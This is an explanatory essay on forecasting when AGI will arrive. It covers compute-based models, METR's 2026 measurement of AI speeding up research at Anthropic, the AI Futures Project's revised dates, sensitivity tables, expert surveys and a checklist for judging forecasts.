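In 2025 John Crox changed two of Davidson's inputs. He used Epoch AI's faster growth rates, which multiply to about 12-fold a year. He also lowered the requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, because AI was already doing some research work. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 could do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks and had about 10^27 effective FLOP. Using Davidson's gap, full automation would require a little over five orders of magnitude more.

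| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then built three scenarios, two of which assume that growth slows because training runs become too expensive. Full automation arrives in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035 in the three scenarios. Crox's headline date of about 2030 is their mean, which is later than 2028 mostly because of the slowest scenario.

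The 2.5 percent figure is a judgment based on early tests and interviews with researchers, and Crox acknowledges that it is hard to ground in data. Early tasks are close together on Davidson's scale, so even if the true share were only 0.25 percent, the requirement would rise by only about 1.5 orders of magnitude, a delay of 17 months at 12-fold growth a year. Widening the gap between 1 and 100 percent from six orders of magnitude to eight, as Crox's slowest scenario does, would add 22 months at the same growth rate.

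In Crox's version, the feedback from AI to AI research brings the date forward by only about a year. Without it, effective compute grows 12-fold a year from 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2024 and reaches 2 × 10^32 FLOP in late 2029. The full model gives late 2028. The difference is small because the inputs already grow so fast that AI has little time to speed up research before it can do all of the research itself.

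Epoch AI's GATE is a later model of the same kind. With its median settings, it predicts AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that Davidson's model ranks all present and future AI systems on a single scale of effective compute and assumes that systems with more of it are more intelligent. Changing the model's inputs cannot fix this weakness. If extra compute improves AI's judgment only slowly, the last few percent of tasks could take far longer to automate than the model predicts. Crox adds that the model allows no time between training an AI and deploying it, which makes the final phase too fast.

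### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project separates coding from judgment. Its model, published in December 2025, has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** An Automated Coder could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. To date it, the model extends METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon that the forecasters guess such a system would need.
2. **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher has as much of it as the best human researcher, and makes human researchers unnecessary.
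3. **Rapid self-improvement.** AI does all the research and may advance to superintelligence, which is far better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task.

Taste matters so much because faster coding soon leaves a company waiting for chips to run its experiments, and better taste gets more out of each experiment. In the fastest simulations, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last. The doublings get quicker in 38 percent of the simulations, and in the rest, growth in the company's computing power can keep progress going.

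The group's earlier model, which it published with AI 2027, dated a slightly stronger milestone called the Superhuman Coder. With median settings, that model gave January 2027 if growth in time horizons accelerated and September 2028 if it stayed exponential. The new model gives December 2031, which is between three and five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five-year difference as follows:

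| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| New settings, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | 1 year |

The first row mostly reflects corrections to mistakes in the old model. That model left out the fact that ideas get harder to find, so a permanent doubling of research speed would have doubled the growth of efficiency forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI of intermediate ability would help.

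Lifland's own forecasts were later than those of both the old and new models. The old model's median for the Superhuman Coder was December 2028, but his was 2030 because he expected the model to contain errors he had not found. The new model gave late 2030 for an Automated Coder, and he set his own median at mid-2032, with an 80 percent range from mid-2027 to 2085. He was again allowing for unknown errors, and he was also worried about a shortage of training data.

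With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the model gave 2029, and he moved his median to 2030. His intuition was that an Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but he trusted the model more.

### Does the trend accelerate?

The pseudonymous blogger titotal wrote the most detailed critique of the AI 2027 timelines model. The forecasters gave a lot of weight to the possibility that time horizons grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. titotal's main objections were that they had assumed this growth curve instead of finding it in the data, that it fitted past horizons poorly, and that it largely determined the predicted date.

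The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. METR's time horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, which is 11.7 doublings in 74 months. An exponential through both points doubles every 6.3 months. A curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last can pass through the same two points, and by April 2025 it doubles every three months. The remaining doublings take 3 + 2.7 + 2.4 months and so on, a sum that never exceeds about 30 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in late 2027. On the exponential, the horizon reaches one working month in September 2028 and never becomes infinite.

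Later results fall between the accelerating curve and the exponential one. The accelerating curve reaches a horizon of 27 hours in February 2026, and the exponential reaches it in May 2027. METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, although on a new set of tasks. The trend has clearly become steeper, but a single increase in the growth rate, for example from reinforcement learning, would also explain that.

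The AI Futures Project kept the accelerating curve as its median assumption for a theoretical reason. If AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite on some date, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. This is a good argument that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, but it does not show that this has begun or how sharp the acceleration is.

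When Kokotajlo assumed exponential growth in the horizon and kept his other settings unchanged, his date for an Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. If the horizon doubled about every four months, as it had in recent data, even exponential growth gave 2030. He was also unsure whether an Automated Coder would need a horizon of only a month or one as long as 100 years.

By August 2026 the group had switched its main measure from time horizons to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the new method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make programmers 20 times as fast. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log 19 / log 2 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.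 That gives a forecast of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

The target is easier to set for uplift, but the starting point is harder to measure. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast in August 2026, the excess over 1 would start at 0.04, and the same calculation would give the spring of 2030.

### How much AI already speeds up research

The figure of 1.04 is plausible, since it is the low end of the speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times that METR measured in an experiment. METR thought these measurements were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an earlier METR experiment, however, programmers systematically overestimated how much AI helped them. Partly because of this, METR (2026) gave little weight to a survey of Anthropic's staff when it reviewed one of the company's risk reports in May. It also cited the survey's small sample and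 the way it framed its questions.

Programmers' code output is easier to measure. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who led METR's first time-horizon study, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' total output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful for AI-written code. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

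The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

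Part of the public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about how hard the tests are fit the data about equally well and give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later acceleration.

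METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One researcher described trying many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

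Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's own estimate was not very different. In August it said publicly that the speedup was below two, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

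Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more:

1. Training compute is not growing any faster, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms normally improve threefold, algorithmic progress has to become 3.3 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.
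2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labor. After several months, the necessary speedup might be about 10 times.

In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12 times. This is close to Cotra's figure, but both numbers are uncertain. METR called the poll result very loose evidence. The square in Cotra's estimate comes from assuming that labor and compute matter equally. If labor counted for two-thirds, the range in the second step would be 3 to 5 times.

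If METR is right, the models described so far have underestimated how soon AI would affect the pace of research. In Crox's central scenario, AI can do at least 20 percent of research tasks by the end of 2026, but overall progress barely speeds up until 2028, when AI can do more than 80 percent of them.

### The 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved earlier throughout 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder in mid-2028. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development.

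| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2031 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

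A Superhuman AI Researcher only needs to be good at AI research. The group's closest equivalent to AGI is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that such AI will arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4 percent. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May moved the date later, because AI's contribution was then growing more slowly than in a typical simulation.

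Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One extends the recent rise in research taste in a straight line, another extends the speedups researchers report, and a third extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can do. They depend heavily on METR's assessment or on data from Anthropic, so they are not independent confirmations. If the true acceleration is nearer the 1.4-fold estimate that includes other companies, and AI accounts for 80 percent of it, AI is speeding up progress only about 1.3-fold, and the case for 2027 is much weaker.

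The group's own scorecard, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), also gives some reason for caution. It put measured progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure the group later raised to about 75 percent. Yet the group now estimates that AI's effect on research is five months ahead of the same scenario. These could both be true, but only if AI that is less capable than the scenario assumed is speeding up research more than the scenario predicted. The forecasters have not settled on an explanation for why their model's prediction was so far off.

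But evidence of a slowdown is also lacking. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought benchmark progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two, but by November 2026 the growth of time horizons had not slowed. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that redactions limit what readers can learn about this.

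AI research needs compute for experiments, so restricting that compute should delay the whole feedback loop. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable at 15 percent from January 2027, with auditors verifying compliance. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay rapid self-improvement by a year. In their example, a company starts with 64 percent of its compute in such research, so the cap cuts its research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, its research compute returns to the original level after about 13 months.

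## Finding which assumptions move the date

A published forecast can have dozens of inputs, but usually only a few of them determine the date. A reader can find them without running the forecaster's model by reducing the forecast to a starting point, a growth rate and a requirement, then changing one at a time.

### Nine dates from one formula

The starting point here is 10^27 FLOP in September 2026, slightly above the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The assumed requirement for AGI is 10^30, 10^33 or 10^36 FLOP with 2026 algorithms, values that cover much of the range forecasters have proposed. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, Cotra's medium-horizon anchor has fallen from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to about 2 × 10^31, and her long-horizon anchor from 10^38 to about 6 × 10^34.

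The table gives the nearest year in which the growing quantity reaches each requirement.

| What grows | Growth per year | 10^30 FLOP | 10^33 FLOP | 10^36 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance only | 1.49-fold | 2044 | 2061 | 2079 |
| Training compute | 4.3-fold | 2031 | 2036 | 2041 |
| Training compute and algorithms | 12.9-fold | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 |

The year 2029 appears only once, with the lowest requirement and the fastest growth. Better chips alone never produce that date, because by the end of 2029 they would let a training run of the same cost and length use only 3.7 times as much compute. For AGI to arrive by then, it would have to need less than 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Even at the pace of Huang's Law, the limit would be about 8 × 10^27 FLOP. Anyone who derives 2029 from chip speed alone must therefore believe that AGI is less than one order of magnitude of compute away.

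Raising the requirement from 10^30 to 10^36 FLOP delays AGI by less than six years in the bottom row and by 35 years in the top row.

### If growth slows after 2028

Suppose budgets stop growing at the end of 2028. Training compute then grows only as fast as chips become cheaper, 1.49-fold a year. Algorithms might keep improving threefold a year, or their progress might slow in the same proportion as compute growth, to 1.35-fold a year, because researchers have less new computing power for experiments.

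| After 2028 | 10^30 FLOP | 10^33 FLOP | 10^36 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms keep their pace | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 |
| Only compute slows | 2030 | 2034 | 2039 |
| Both slow | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
| Compute slows, and algorithms never improve | 2038 | 2055 | 2073 |

If algorithms improve, the slowdown hardly matters for the lowest compute requirement, because effective compute reaches about 4 × 10^29 FLOP before the slowdown begins. For the highest requirement, the slowdown can add 15 years to the forecast. How long investors will keep paying therefore matters much more to a forecaster who thinks AGI needs a great deal of compute than to one who thinks it needs relatively little.

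### One change at a time

The middle case, which assumes a requirement of 10^33 FLOP and no slowdown, gives a date of early 2032. Each row below changes only one input.

| Input | Middle case | Changed to | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run so far | 10^27 FLOP | 3 × 10^27 | late 2031 |
| Requirement | 10^33 FLOP | 10^30 | 2029 |
| | | 10^36 | 2035 |
| Growth of training compute | 4.3-fold | 5-fold | late 2031 |
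| | | 1.7-fold | 2035 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3-fold | 10-fold | 2030 |
| | | 1.5-fold | 2034 |
| Overall pace | 12.9-fold | twice as fast on a log scale | 2029 |
| Slowdown after 2028 | none | compute and algorithms both slow | 2040 |

The forecast depends most on the slowdown, followed by the requirement, the growth of compute and the overall pace. An undisclosed training run three times as large as Astra's would barely change it. The doubled pace corresponds to METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If all developers could sustain that pace, even a requirement of 10^33 FLOP could be met in 2029. The speedup would have to come from faster progress in AI research rather than faster chips.

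Changing one input at a time can understate the delay from changing several. A requirement of 10^36 FLOP, compute growth of 1.7-fold and algorithmic progress of 1.5-fold delay the date by 2.7, 3.1 and 2.0 years when each is changed alone. Adding these delays gives 2040, but making all three changes together gives 2049, because the slower growth has to cover a larger increase in compute. Someone who doubts several inputs has to recalculate the date with all of them changed.

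### From single dates to ranges

Nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires to within a factor of a thousand, so a single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. A better forecast gives every uncertain input a range and reports the probability of AGI by each year. Forecasters usually do this by simulation. They draw a random value for each input from its range, calculate a date, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often AGI arrives by each year.

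A simple version needs only a bell curve for the amount of compute AGI requires. Suppose one forecaster's best guess is 10^33 FLOP, with about a two-in-three chance that the requirement lies between 10^30 and 10^36. A second forecaster has the same best guess but a wider two-in-three range, from 10^27 to 10^39. Both give equal weight to no slowdown, a slowdown in compute only, and a slowdown in both compute and algorithms. Both also rule out requirements below 10^27 FLOP, since a training run of about that size has not produced AGI by their definition.

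| AGI by the end of | Narrower requirement | Wider requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 16% | 20% |
| 2035 | 62% | 51% |
| 2040 | 81% | 69% |
| 2050 | 95% | 87% |

The first forecaster's median is early 2034, with the middle 80 percent of the probability between late 2028 and 2045. The second forecaster's median is late 2035, with the middle 80 percent between 2028 and 2054. The second forecaster is less certain and gives a higher chance both to AGI by 2029 and to AGI after 2050. Not knowing what AGI requires is therefore a poor reason to be confident that it is far away.

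These percentages are only as reliable as the three futures they are based on. None of the three includes a deliberate pause, which would delay AGI, or AI that keeps speeding up research, which would bring it sooner. A simulation can also go wrong by drawing growth in compute and algorithms independently. If a shortage of chips would slow both, independent draws produce too many futures in which fast growth in one makes up for slow growth in the other.

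### What other forecasters expect

Forecasts made by other methods provide a partial check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most systematic one from 2026, a survey of AI experts and superforecasters. In April and May, the panel considered a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

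The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI in this sense would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and 2047. The experts' middle 50 percent range ran from 2039 to 2065. These dates leave out the 20 percent chance that AGI does not come this century. Including it, the experts' chance by 2039 is about 20 percent instead of 25, and their chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines the medians of separate answers.)

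The question was also unusual in asking when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, so the date includes the time needed to persuade them. Forecasts about other people's judgments are easy to misread. The organizers had to revise an earlier report and its announcement, Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, after an error involving this kind of framing.

The heads of AI companies and several well-known researchers expect AGI much sooner. Kanchwala reports that Demis Hassabis put it three to five years away earlier in 2026, then two to three years away in October. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Shane Legg gives a 65 percent chance of "minimal AGI", an easier standard, before 2028.

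In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

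| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, at limited cost | median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | the same | median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
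| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | superintelligence able to overthrow the government | one in three within a year |

### Definitions or the world?

Some of these differences come from the definitions. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and asked when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid for. The median answer was 10 years for half the tasks, 25 years for 90 percent and 50 years for 99 percent. The same group's median answers were therefore up to 40 years apart, depending on the share of tasks in the question.

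The wording of a survey question can change the forecast even when the milestone is nearly the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 survey whose two medians were 69 years apart. According to AI Impacts, both of its milestones require machines to be better and cheaper than human workers. Yet respondents put a 10 percent chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2027, and the same chance on machines being able to take over every occupation by 2037. The survey also asked some people for the year that matched a given probability and others for the probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can shift the estimates by 10 to 15 years.

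Legg's forecast shows how much the date can depend on the definition of AGI. He has described AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, objects that this moves the goalposts from what the two had publicly discussed the year before. Choosing full AGI instead of minimal AGI would move Legg's date by three to six years, going by the gap The Decoder reported.

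If one milestone is harder than another, it can't be more likely to arrive by a given year, so forecasts that imply otherwise must differ in more than their definitions. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Such AI would almost certainly also beat a 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work. If the expert panel's members shared those beliefs, they should give this easier milestone at least as high a chance by then, but they give it only about 20 percent by 2039. High running costs and delays in reaching agreement could explain a few years of the difference, but the rest comes from disagreement about how AI will develop.

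Part of the gap may exist because the panel answered before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September and before METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November. But the experts may not change their forecasts much in response to new evidence. In one group, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact in 2040 twice, nine months apart, and 74 percent changed their forecast by no more than one point on a ten-point scale.

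Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because both speakers address the same event. Daniel Kokotajlo gives a chance of more than 50 percent that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20 percent. Those are odds of more than one to one and about one to four, a difference that a single strong piece of evidence could remove. A headline that compared 2027 with 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation, would make the two seem much further apart than they are.

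The panel also made a forecast that readers can check soon. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2030, and its median superforecaster said 2028. METR's November figures suggest that the best public models were already at about five hours. Even at METR's original doubling time of 207 days, models would reach eight hours in spring 2027. If the experts are about three years too late on such a near milestone, their forecast of 2050 deserves less trust, though AI has improved most quickly in software.

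### If computation is not the obstacle

All the calculations so far assume that enough computation, with suitable algorithms, produces AGI. If AGI also needs an ability that nobody knows how to train, more computing power alone will not produce it.

Continual learning is the most discussed candidate. A new employee learns from each week of work, while a language model largely stops learning when its training ends. Patel writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he has argued for a year and a half that missing learning abilities make models less productive. He points out that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot replace his video editor. Such a gap would not show up in a forecast based on FLOP, or even in one based on well-specified software tasks.

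To add this objection to the calculation, suppose AGI also needs a discovery that has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, however much compute developers have. For the first forecaster above, the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 falls from 16 percent to about 5 percent, and the median moves from 2034 to 2038. If the yearly chance is only 2 percent, the discovery alone has a median wait of 34 years, and compute hardly affects the date. How much the objection matters therefore depends on how hard the discovery is, which forecasters can't estimate from hardware trends.

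Patel nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI will do the research that closes the gap. He argues that a computer can score many results in AI research, such as the error in predicting unseen text or the speed at which a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Better learning methods also tend to work on many kinds of task. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation, and it now also generates images and writes code.

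One of his readers, Cindy Wu, replied that scoring is the difficult part. To train for a vague ability, researchers first have to turn it into a measure that models can't cheat on, and she thinks this is most of the work of making AGI. Early evidence favors her view. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a test in which leading AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. But they plan to repeat the test with better models, and one round of rejections doesn't show how long the gap will last.

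They also argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's abilities. For example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

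This objection applies much more to forecasts of transformative AI than to forecasts of AGI, although slow adoption can still delay AGI indirectly. If customers take a long time to find uses for AI, developers earn less, and the slowdown in spending after 2028 becomes more likely.

The main reply to both objections is that models have kept acquiring abilities that skeptics have long said larger models would lack. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind, and AI did so 21 months after the survey. Todd himself had expected models to score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and they reached 94 percent by September.

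This record is strong evidence against claims that progress is about to stop, but weaker evidence that compute is enough. The most striking successes are in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and they probably came more from new training methods than from larger training runs. That fits the more modest claim that researchers with growing amounts of compute have kept finding ways around obstacles.

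The record favors the skeptics on organizations. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Even people who underestimated what AI could do were mostly right that it would change the economy little in the short run.

### Checking a published forecast

These questions catch most of the problems in a forecast based on computing power:

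1. **What has to exist on the forecast date?** Look for the share of tasks, the people AI has to match and any limit on cost. A forecast for "AGI" with none of these is hard to compare with anything.
2. **What does the forecast assume will happen?** A median may apply only if AGI arrives this century, or only if nobody slows development.
3. **Do the growth rate and the requirement match?** Chip speed should not stand in for training compute, and a requirement that assumes 2026 algorithms already includes all progress before 2026.
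4. **What happens if spending stops growing in 2028, or the requirement is a thousand times higher?** If the forecaster doesn't say, the formula gives a rough answer in a few minutes.
5. **How wide is the range, and what kind of range is it?** A middle 50 percent range looks much narrower than an 80 percent one. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) had to convert forecasters' ranges to 80 percent intervals partly by guesswork.
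6. **Does the evidence overlap with that of other forecasts?** Three forecasts that all rely on METR's time horizons are not three independent confirmations.
7. **What does the forecaster expect in the next year?** Erdil, for instance, expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Predictions like these let readers test a forecaster's judgment long before the date for AGI.
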